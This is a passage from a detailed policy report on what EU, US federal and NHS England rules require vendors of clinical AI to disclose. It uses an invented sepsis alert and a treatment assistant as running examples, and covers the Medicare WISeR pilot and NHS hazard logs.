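Until August 2028, device law alone governs the vendor's changes to the product. Depending on the class of device and the kind of assessment, the vendor may need its notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety or performance. The hospital receives revised instructions if the change affects what they cover. An unannounced update to the treatment assistant's underlying model would be as much of a problem under both EU laws as under an FDA plan. The omnibus is meant to reduce this risk by requiring the vendor and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Failing to do so is punishable by a fine. The hospital has no right to see that agreement.

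### Registration and public databases

The AI Act creates a public database that covers only systems classed as high-risk under Annex III. The vendor of an emergency call sorter will have to register it and upload its instructions for use, which anyone can then read. The sepsis alert and the treatment assistant are high-risk because they are medical devices, so their vendors will not have to register them. It is hard to see why the public should have access to the instructions for software that sorts emergency calls but not for software that determines when a nurse checks for sepsis.

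Vendors must also register products that are on the Annex III list but that they believe are not high-risk. The omnibus removed the summary of the vendor's reasons from the registration entry. The vendor must still write an assessment and show it to any national authority that asks for it.

Medical devices have a separate database, Eudamed, whose main modules became compulsory in May 2026. It lists each product with its manufacturer, risk class and certificate. For class III devices, it must also include a summary of safety and clinical performance that the notified body has checked. The public would therefore get a summary for the sepsis alert if it is in class III, but not if it is in class IIb. The summary would cover clinical evidence and remaining risks, which should include the cap, but it would not have to explain the threshold. The treatment assistant would have no summary in either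 of its likely classes.

### What audits of CE-marked products found

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), the best-known audit, predates all the high-risk duties. Fehr, Citro and colleagues searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and Eudamed for answers to 55 questions about the development, testing, ethics and limits of 14 CE-marked class IIb radiology products. A full answer scored one point and a partial answer half a point. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible total, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data was often missing, and vendors rarely described how a product's limits differed between groups of patients or medical settings.

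The researchers had access only to public information, and hospitals that bought the products may have received fuller instructions. Device law requires vendors with websites to publish safety and performance information there, but it does not require answers to many of the 55 questions, including most of those on ethics. A low score on limits is therefore more worrying than a low score on ethics.

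Scientific evidence has become easier to find since then. Antonissen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products that were CE-marked in 2023 and found at least one for 66% of them, compared with 36% of 100 products in a similar 2020 review. The share with evidence of effects beyond accuracy, such as on doctors' decisions or patients' health, rose from 18% to 31%. Fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendors.

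More papers do not necessarily mean more disclosure about settings. A study can report how many tumours a product detects without explaining why its maker chose that balance of misses and false alarms, and the product may have changed since the study. Both audits also cover only radiology, where the software usually marks a finding on an image for a specialist to check, so neither is much of a guide to what a language model vendor would publish about a preference for cheaper drugs. Before signing a contract for either of the invented products, a hospital would do better to ask for the current instructions for use, which the vendor must already have written, and then ask about anything they leave out.

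## EU rules for the general-purpose models underneath

The treatment assistant's vendor did not train the language model inside its product, so it may be unable to answer some of a hospital's questions about that model. The AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop such models, whether or not anyone uses the models in medicine. These rules began to apply in August 2025, three years before the Act's main duties on AI in medical devices.

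### Who receives what

The current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives the developer three disclosure duties. It must keep technical documentation and provide it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must make a smaller set of information available to downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that intend to build the model into their own products. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The treatment assistant's vendor is a downstream provider, but the hospital is not, so the hospital has a right only to the public summary.

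That summary is unlikely to help a hospital much. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act's explanation that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Lawmakers intended it largely for copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. A hospital might learn that the training text included medical journals, but not how much of it concerned older diabetes drugs or which answers the developer's raters rewarded.

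Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for very capable models that could cause large-scale harm. A vendor that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have all its parameters but no description of how the developer trained it.

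### Enforcement since August 2026

Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The duties already apply to newer models, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

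The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model developers, takes them as a sign that the Office expects developers to have their documentation ready.

A vendor that thinks a model developer has withheld required information can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A hospital cannot use this channel because it does not build on the model. The AI Office's general complaint tool covers only AI systems that the office supervises, and the 2026 omnibus normally leaves medical devices to national authorities.

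### The two lists compared

The table compares the two annexes that set out the minimum contents of the documents. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the file for the authorities, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) covers the information for vendors.

| Subject | File for the authorities (Annex XI) | Information for the vendor (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Methods and techniques | Not listed |
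| Design choices | The key choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them | Not listed |
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Listed | Not listed |
| Data curation | Type, origin and curation of the data, how the developer obtained and selected them, how many there are | Type, origin and curation of the data |
| Bias in the data | Methods of detecting it, where applicable | Not listed |
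| Alignment and fine-tuning | A detailed description, for models with systemic risk | Not listed |

Of the four subjects that matter most here, the developer has to tell the vendor only about data curation, which covers a little of the post-training. As with the US source attributes, the developer could write "human preference ratings from contractors, filtered for quality" and leave out what it told the contractors to prefer. Unlike in the US case, the vendor would not know those instructions either.

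The vendor can argue that the developer must disclose more than Annex XII lists. The annex is a minimum, and Article 53 also requires the developer's information to give vendors "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. From August 2028, the treatment assistant's vendor will have to record what its system is designed to optimise for, which it can hardly do fully without knowing what the developer optimised the model for.

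The developer would reply that the vendor only has to describe its own choices, and that Article 53 protects trade secrets. The vendor's argument seems strong enough to obtain a general statement, such as "we rewarded cautious answers to medical questions", but probably not the raters' full instructions. The argument is weaker until 2028, when the vendor's duty begins. The Commission could settle this without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend both annexes as technology develops.

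### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping their documentation up to date and giving vendors the relevant parts. It includes a model documentation form that combines the two annexes and marks who should receive each item. The entries on the training process and the reasons for design choices are for the authorities, while those on the type, origin and curation of data also go to vendors. Signatories also promise to answer a vendor's requests for further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. This promise is probably more useful to the treatment assistant's vendor than the form, and answers are normally due within 14 days.

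By August 2025 the signatories to the code of practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency duties. Developers that did not sign must still comply with Article 53. The European Union states in the omnibus that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office could still find a signatory's documentation inadequate.

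### When fine-tuning makes a vendor the model's provider

The treatment assistant's vendor trained the licensed model further on its own raters' judgments. A company that does this may become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. The rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

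The vendor would be nowhere near that. Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. The model has 200 billion parameters, and the vendor trains it once on 50,000 rated answers of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or 100 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 200 billion × 100 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰

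The vendor's post-training used about 1/83,000 of the computing power that would bring it under Article 53, so the vendor will have to document it only as part of its medical device. Computing power is a reasonable guide to how much more a modified model might be able to do, but it poorly reflects how far the model's preferences have moved. A few thousand rated answers might be enough to switch a model from favouring the SGLT2 inhibitor to favouring the sulfonylurea.

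A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when it changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by selling a general chatbot as a medical device that recommends treatments. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

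### Supply contracts

Article 25 also requires the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on information and technical access. The omnibus added "AI model" to the list of parts the agreement covers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. For medical devices, the agreement requirement starts in August 2028, and it would no longer apply directly if lawmakers moved devices to Section B. Article 53 should still apply after such a move because it regulates the model rather than the device.

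*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how these agreements could work. Schnurr argues that a supplier has to provide only what the vendor needs to meet a specific duty, and that the vendor may request more information about parts that affect the product's risks more. By that measure, the treatment assistant's vendor has a strong claim to information about the model, because the model writes every recommendation.

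Vendors can have difficulty finding someone to sign the agreement, because many reach a model through a cloud company and have no contract with its developer. Schnurr would apply Article 25 only to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system, and let each supplier get what it needs from the one before it. The cloud company would then owe the vendor information that only the developer has. He also thinks suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the project behind the paper, and a narrow reading of suppliers' duties would suit them. But Schnurr is right that a vendor cannot make an agreement with a company it has no dealings with and may not be able to identify.

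The same problem arises with open models. Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so the developer of an open model formally owes the vendor an agreement. But the vendor may have just downloaded the model, and the developer may not know the vendor exists.

Schnurr suggests that a supplier could give very sensitive information, such as where training data came from, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the vendor. As with the FDA's proposed master file, the vendor and the hospital would not receive the information. Schnurr accepts that Article 25 does not currently provide for either option.

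### Whether developers must announce updates

Article 53 requires developers to keep their documentation up to date, but not to tell vendors when they change a model. A developer could change the model, update the documentation the same day and comply fully, while the vendor kept selling the treatment assistant, unaware of the change. Schnurr lists upcoming changes among the things a supplier may know and a vendor may not.

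A supply contract could require thirty days' notice of a new model version and the right to keep using the old one while the vendor tests the replacement. Article 25 mentions neither term, but once the vendor's own duties apply, the vendor could argue that it needs both to comply. Until then, notice depends on what the vendor can negotiate.

### Where knowledge of post-training is lost

Suppose the model's developer told its raters to prefer drugs with a long safety record. The model would then lean towards the sulfonylurea before the vendor added its own preference for cheaper care. This is what each party would probably learn:

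| Party | The developer's post-training | The vendor's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Everything | Little or nothing |
| AI Office | The method, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, if it requests the file | Nothing |
| Vendor | The type and origin of the ratings | Everything |
| Notified body | Whatever the vendor could find out | The vendor's file, from August 2028 |
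| Hospital | Perhaps the name of the model | Whatever the instructions for use disclose |

The biggest loss of information is between the developer and the vendor. The AI Office could see that the developer rewarded certain kinds of answer, but it has little reason to think about diabetes drugs. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control among the large-scale risks for the most advanced models. The notified body has a medical reason to look, but it sees only the vendor's file. Even the AI Office might not learn of the instruction about safety records, because a developer could consider it too minor to count as a key design choice.

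### What developers publish voluntarily

Some developers publish more than the law requires. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024 and revised several times since, describes how the company wants its models to behave and often explains why. A vendor can therefore learn something from it about OpenAI's design choices and aims, which Annex XII does not cover. The Spec contains much less about the training method and does not describe the training data. OpenAI has said that it uses the document to guide the people who rate answers, but the document is too general to show how they would rank two acceptable diabetes drugs.

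The Model Spec's ranking of instructions matters directly to hospitals. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the vendor building on the model, then the user's. If the treatment assistant's system prompt required it to list the cheaper drug first and a clinician typed "ignore the price", the model should normally follow the vendor, though the clinician would probably expect the opposite. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, however, and a model may behave differently.

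The vendor can find out some of the rest by running its close cases on both the licensed model, before adding any training or instructions, and the finished assistant. If the licensed model chose the sulfonylurea in 70% of cases and the assistant in 85%, the vendor could tell the hospital that much of the preference was already in the licensed model.

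## Buying by US federal agencies

A federal agency that buys the treatment assistant can require access to the system prompt as a condition of sale, and White House policy lists system prompts among the things an agency may ask about. The main federal buyers of clinical AI, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the military health system, are large enough to negotiate for such information. The VA runs hospitals for veterans, and the military health system treats serving members of the armed forces and their families.

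The policy comes from two memoranda by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) covers AI of all kinds. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) followed in December 2025 and adds requirements for large language models. The memoranda specify what agencies should put in contracts, and only the contract binds the vendor. Neither applies to national security systems, which probably don't include software for ordinary care in a military hospital.

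### Rules for every AI product

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when they renew them. It exempts common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors. A health-record package with a sepsis alert probably would not qualify, because the general public cannot readily buy one.

The requirements vary a lot in strength:

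| Subject | What the agency does | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trial before purchase | Tests the products that vendors offer | Must, as far as practicable |
| Monitoring | Secures the right to evaluate the product regularly, with the access and time this takes | Must |
| Test data | Uses data it has defined itself, as close as possible to real use, and keeps them from the vendor | Must for independent evaluations; the vendor "should not" have access |
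| Documentation for high-impact uses | Tells vendors what they will have to provide | Must |
| New versions | Requires them to meet performance standards before release | Encouraged |
| New AI features | Requires notice before the vendor adds them | Should consider, where relevant |

A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is the primary basis for a decision with a significant effect on, among other things, human life or well-being. The sepsis alert's vendor might argue that the nurse's judgment is the primary basis, since the alert only sends the nurse to the bedside. That argument is weaker when the software doesn't issue an alert, because the nurse may have no reason to go. If the VA treats the alert as high-impact, it should require enough information from the vendor to complete an impact assessment. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought,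 2025), the companion memorandum on how agencies use AI, requires them to stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review.

### Testing the sepsis alert

No item in M-25-22 mentions alert thresholds or caps, but the VA could find both by testing. Suppose it runs the sepsis alert on a month of past records from one ward, hour by hour, and gets back every score and every alert. Alerts would begin at a score of 6% for most patients and 4% for one group, and on busy days they would stop after the twentieth. The VA could then count the septic patients who got no alert because of the cap, and work out the ratio of harms that the 6% threshold implies.

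The test works only if the vendor supplies the scores and leaves the cap on. With the alerts alone, the VA would see the cap but not the thresholds. Someone would also have to compare the right groups. Comparing patients by sex or age is easy, but a comparison of patients on and off dialysis is less likely. The VA would not learn why the vendor chose these settings, but it would learn more about them than any of the US or EU disclosure rules guarantees. It would also learn how the alert performs on its own patients, who are mostly older men and may differ from those in the vendor's training data.

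An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to check or, where practicable, repeat. That would mean less work for the VA, but the vendor would be more likely to test what it already knows works well.

Other hospitals would learn little from this. The memorandum bars contracts from preventing an agency from sharing test methods and results internally, but it does not protect sharing them with outsiders. It also requires the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, to build an online collection of buying advice, which only executive branch agencies can open. A private hospital considering the same sepsis alert would have to repeat the VA's test.

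Even the VA is less certain to learn of later changes. If the vendor raised the threshold to 7%, it could argue that it had added no new feature and so owed no notice. The VA would do better to have the contract explicitly require notice of changes to thresholds and caps.

### Two levels of information about language models

M-26-04 carries out *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

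Agencies must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies. M-26-04 sets the minimum information they must request in every solicitation for a language model, and the fuller information they may request if the planned use calls for it. They must also ask about models inside other software, which matters for a product like the treatment assistant.

| Item | Mandatory to request? | What it might reveal about the treatment assistant |
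|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Whether the model's developer permits medical use |
| Model, system or data cards | Yes | A summary of the base model's training, risks and test scores |
| User resources, such as tutorials | Yes | How the vendor expects clinicians to use it |
| A way to report bad outputs | Yes | Nothing in itself |
| Training and post-training that affect factual accuracy | No | Some of the raters' instructions |
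| System prompts, especially for incomplete, contradictory or debatable information | No | The sentence about cost |
| Types of output that filters restrict | No | Perhaps the deletion of the second-best drug |
| Bias tests and benchmark scores | No | Results on whatever the vendor chose to test |
| Controls for the buyer, including features that cite sources | No | Whether the VA can add its own instructions |
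| Changes by a vendor that did not develop the model | No | The vendor's own fine-tuning, prompts and filters |

The fuller set also includes adversarial testing, training done outside the United States, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments.

An agency could meet the minimum with documents that don't describe the treatment assistant as a clinical product. The developer of the base model usually writes the use policy and the cards, before the vendor adds the preference for cheaper drugs. The vendor could forward these documents with a user guide and an email address, and disclose nothing about that preference.

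The last row of the table is much better. It covers fine-tuning, system prompts and filters, and it applies to exactly the kind of company that sells the treatment assistant. No other rule discussed so far deals as directly with what a vendor did to somebody else's model. But the VA has to decide to request this information, and even then the list does not include the library that the assistant searches or whose costs the vendor had in mind.

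Agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters. A vendor would struggle to argue that its system prompt is such data, because the order names disclosing the system prompt as one way to comply. OMB also accepts that a reseller may know little about the model, and that how much it can learn depends on the developer's cooperation. If the developer's raters preferred drugs with a long safety record, the VA might not learn this from either the reseller or the developer.

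The agency should write the information requirements into the contract as material to eligibility and payment. It can then end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the product. Patients and competing vendors cannot enforce any of this because the order creates no rights for them.

### Political neutrality and clinical choices

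The order was written for cases such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, not for choices between diabetes drugs. Preferring the cheaper of two drugs is not partisan in any ordinary sense, so the vendor could truthfully call the treatment assistant politically neutral without mentioning cost. The principle fits better where medical advice and political belief overlap, as with abortion.

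The truth-seeking requirement comes closer to applying. If trials of the two drugs disagree and a filter cuts the answer to a single recommendation, the filter may also remove the uncertainty that the model is supposed to acknowledge. The VA could reasonably call that a breach. But the facts can be clear without settling which drug to choose, and an assistant that accurately reports the risk of low blood sugar and still lists the sulfonylurea first has said nothing false.

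The item on system prompts is wider than either principle because it includes information "subject to individual interpretation". That wording covers an instruction about what to do when the evidence is close. The vendor might object that requests for the fuller set should focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. The VA could answer that it also needs the information to assess a high-impact use under M-25-22. M-26-04 lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, if the solicitation lists the relevant criteria. A solicitation could therefore award points for explaining how a product chooses between two acceptable treatments.

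The order's method is more relevant to clinical choices than its subject is. The order lets a developer build in a judgment if the user can readily see it, and an equivalent rule for medicine would let the assistant prefer cheaper drugs as long as the clinician knew. OMB suggests testing for bias with pairs of prompts on political topics, and a similar test could work for clinical recommendations. The VA could submit the same diabetes case twice with the two drugs' prices swapped. If the assistant recommended the cheaper drug both times, the VA would know that price was driving the recommendation, even without having read the system prompt.

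### Objections to the order

The order calls for neutrality but describes bias almost entirely in terms of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Its list of DEI concepts includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". That could cause trouble in medicine, where whether to correct for race is sometimes a scientific question. Suppose the treatment assistant's system prompt told it to use the kidney function equation that omits race. One official might see a political choice, even though a national task force recommended that equation. Another might object to the older equation, which includes race, because the order also counts discrimination by race as DEI.

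The vendor could protect itself by disclosing the instruction, as the order permits. A cautious vendor might instead drop a useful correction, or describe it so vaguely that nobody objects. Either would be a bad result for a disclosure policy, though no one has yet shown that this has happened with clinical products.

The order's justification is that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but may be selective about the AI it buys. The order also directs OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply. The distinction between regulating and buying is a fair answer to the charge of censorship, since a vendor can still sell the same product to private hospitals, but it is a weaker answer for a vendor that sells mainly to the VA.

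Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, also criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is right about the memorandum on its own, since agencies must ask for the vendor's test results but need not run tests themselves. The rules on independent evaluation in M-25-22 partly address this. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend, so a long contract with no option coming up could go unchanged for years.

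M-26-04 itself may not last that long. It expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The proposed standard clause

GSA has been trying to turn parts of this policy into standard contract wording. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any kind of AI. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates that draft to March 6 and a substantially revised one to June 17. The revised clause covers only language models that process government data, so it no longer applies to the sepsis alert.

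The clause's most useful feature for the treatment assistant is that its duties pass down the supply chain. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, they would reach model developers that have no contract with the government. This could help a vendor whose supplier will not answer questions. However, the clause mainly protects the government's data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision exempts trade secrets from its documentation duties, and a vendor could try to use that exemption to withhold its system prompt or its raters' instructions. The revision also dropped a licence for the government to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", capped what a vendor pays when an agency removes its product, and gave vendors written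 notice and time to fix a breach before termination.

The clause was still a proposal in July. EPIC's *Government AI Use* lists an October 6 FedScoop article on the "praise and concern" the clause had drawn. A vendor bidding this winter should follow the wording in the solicitation rather than either draft.

### What agencies have managed to obtain

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, along with any waivers from the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Inventories from before the current memoranda suggest that agencies often bought systems they knew little about. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* counted at least 25 systems affecting safety or rights for which agencies reported that no documentation of the training and evaluation data existed. Agencies had no access to the source code for at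 least 105 such systems. They left the documentation question blank for another 51 systems and the source code question blank for another 60.

These figures cover the whole government, and some of the systems were still in development or on order. Source code also matters less than documentation for most of the choices discussed here. It might show the sepsis alert's cap, but not what the treatment assistant's raters had rewarded. The inventories are evidence that earlier documentation rules had not yet worked, but they are weaker evidence that the current rules will fail.

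### What Medicare learned from WISeR

WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, began in January 2026 and covers 13 medical services. It shows what a government customer can find out once a product is in use. It may not count as a purchase under M-25-22, because participating companies applied to join and signed participation agreements with CMS. But CMS chose them, pays them and monitors their work, much as a buyer would.

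According to EFF, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and would automatically approve every request until it was ready. This override was the simplest form of post-processing. The public learned of it only in September 2026, from the first large batch of records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit.

EFF released a second batch on October 27. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, put it at more than 800 pages. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes CMS's letters to four of the six vendors:

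| Vendor and state | What CMS found | The vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, against a limit of three | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | An online portal still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start and said that clinical review was unaffected |
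| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

Most of these are administrative failures, and a model card would not have predicted any of them. CMS found them through deadlines, complaints and counts of decisions. The finding about Virtix comes closest to showing a value-laden choice, because a pattern of denials can reveal a strict setting that nobody has described. EFF reports that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. The cause might be a strict model, strict reviewers or many unsuitable requests, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

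As Hanson points out, the letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care. But an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

CMS itself chose the pay formula, and that choice reflects a value judgment. According to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), vendors receive up to 20% of the savings from denials. At 20%, a vendor earns $200 for denying a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS pays vendors less if their quality scores are poor, but the records show a reduction of only 5% to 10%, which would still leave at least $180. A vendor earns nothing for a denial that the patient overturns on appeal. This discourages plainly wrong denials, but much less where patients rarely appeal.

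The Texas approval rate was 62% at first and 84% after review. Nonalgorithmic presents these figures alongside the October records, but they were public by March, when EFF cited them in its complaint from Washington Post reporting. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* adds that the reviewing physicians worked for Cohere Health, the vendor that supplied the software for Texas. Cohere's chief medical officer expected approvals to rise as doctors learned what paperwork to send, so some of the first refusals may have been due to missing documents rather than medical judgment.

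CMS's main defence is that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). EFF replies that software often sways the people who check it, and questions whether reviewers have the time and authority to disagree. The Texas figures suggest that reviewers there overruled first decisions fairly often, but they don't cover the other five states.

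How the vendors' models work remains mostly unknown. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy, bias and invented answers, but it lists none among the documents released so far. The vendors' applications may describe some. CMS cannot tell from a count of late letters what a model was trained to treat as unnecessary care. To learn this, it would have to ask for the training targets and thresholds or run its own test cases.

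GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in May that the notice launching the WISeR pilot was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress first. The Senate voted in July not to take up a repeal, while a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

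## Buying by the NHS in England

CMS discovered most of WISeR's problems after the pilot had begun. The National Health Service (NHS) in England expects a vendor to list the ways its product could harm patients, and what it has done about each, before a hospital buys the product. None of the rules discussed so far gives buyers such a risk analysis.

NHS hospitals belong to public bodies called trusts, which do much of their own buying. NHS England, the national body that oversees them, writes the forms and guidance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices.

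### What the vendor hands over

The main form is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, data exchange with other systems, and ease of use. The current form dates from February 24, 2026, and trusts had until April 6 to stop using the old one, according to NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works*. The vendor must keep an up-to-date form for every version of its product and should provide it on request. A trust should not write its own version, but it can add questions on subjects the form doesn't cover. None of the five areas deals specifically with AI, so a trust could add a question asking for the treatment assistant's system prompt.

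For clinical safety, the vendor supplies the documents it has produced under DCB0129, a standard for companies that make health software. It must appoint a clinical safety officer (a clinician trained in digital risks). It must also keep a hazard log (a table of what could go wrong and how the vendor has dealt with it) and write a clinical safety case report. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) describes a safety case as an explicit argument, with supporting evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The vendor can give every customer the same safety case, but a matching standard, DCB0160, requires each trust to assess the product again for its own wards and staff.

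DTAC is "not legally required" (NHS England, *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*), but trusts review the form when they buy. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) calls both safety standards legal requirements. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty, under which NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards. This generally means following them unless there is a good reason not to.

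Parliament has strengthened the law behind the standards, which has provided for a duty to comply since July 2025 and has allowed that duty to extend to IT companies since February 2026. But NHS England will probably use the new powers only when it revises the current standards, which date from 2018. It consulted on revisions until September 11, 2026.

| Document or rule | Who must act | Legal force in early December 2026 |
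|---|---|---|
| DTAC form | The vendor completes it and the trust assesses it | None of its own; in practice a condition of purchase |
| DCB0129 | Vendor | Not yet directly binding on vendors; trusts check it when they buy |
| DCB0160 | Trust | The trust must have regard to it |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Manufacturer, if the product is a device | Binding |
| Guidance on AI that drafts notes | Trust | Advice |

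### The sepsis alert in a hazard log

For each hazard, the vendor describes the causes and the possible effect on a patient. It rates the severity and likelihood of that effect and combines them into a score, usually from 1 (lowest) to 5. It then lists the controls that reduce the risk and scores what remains. The sepsis alert's log might contain these entries, with invented ratings:

| | Missed patient | Ignored alert | Blocked alert |
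|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The software sends no alert for a septic patient | A nurse ignores a correct alert | The software withholds a correct alert |
| Cause | The patient scores below the 6% threshold | The threshold produces five false alarms for each patient caught | The ward has already had twenty alerts that day |
| Effect | Late treatment, perhaps death | The same | The same |
| Initial risk | Major severity, high likelihood: 4 | Major, medium: 3 | Major, medium: 3 |
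| Control | Tests of the threshold on past records; nurses' usual checks | The cap of twenty alerts | A notice on the ward's screen that alerts have stopped |
| Remaining risk | Major, low: 3 | Major, very low: 2 | Major, low: 3 |

A log like this would record settings that the US source attributes could miss, because a vendor can hardly explain how its software might miss a septic patient without mentioning the threshold and the cap. It would also show how the settings interact, because the cap controls one hazard and causes another. The 4% threshold for one group would also be listed as a control.

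The log records less about the value judgment itself, because the vendor scores each hazard separately and never has to state how many false alarms are worth one avoided miss. The scores are also coarse. In the earlier invented test, the change from 6% to 7% raised the number of missed septic patients from seven to nine per thousand patients, and a vendor could call either figure "low". DCB0129 covers only clinical risk to patients, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, so a nurse's wasted time counts only if it affects somebody's care.

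The safety case report is a better place for the judgment, because in it the vendor has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor might write that nurses on its pilot wards considered five false alarms acceptable for each patient caught. A trust could disagree with that, or ask its own nurses. But the vendor might instead write only that it had reduced the risk as far as practicable, and the trust could accept this unless its safety officer objected.

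Vendors also fill in the same template differently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by a company that runs more than 25 courses a year on the standards, describes wide disagreement about the headings "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls". If the sepsis alert's vendor counted its threshold tests as an existing control, it might score the initial risk of a missed patient as 3. The log would then show no reduction in risk, even though the product hadn't changed.

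A trust may not see the vendor's full hazard log unless it asks. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises trusts to request the vendor's DCB0129 documentation, but equates this with the safety case report, which is a summary. A trust that wants every entry should request the hazard log by name. It needs the details for its own DCB0160 assessment because, for example, twenty alerts a day may be plenty for a twelve-bed ward but far too few for a busy admissions unit.

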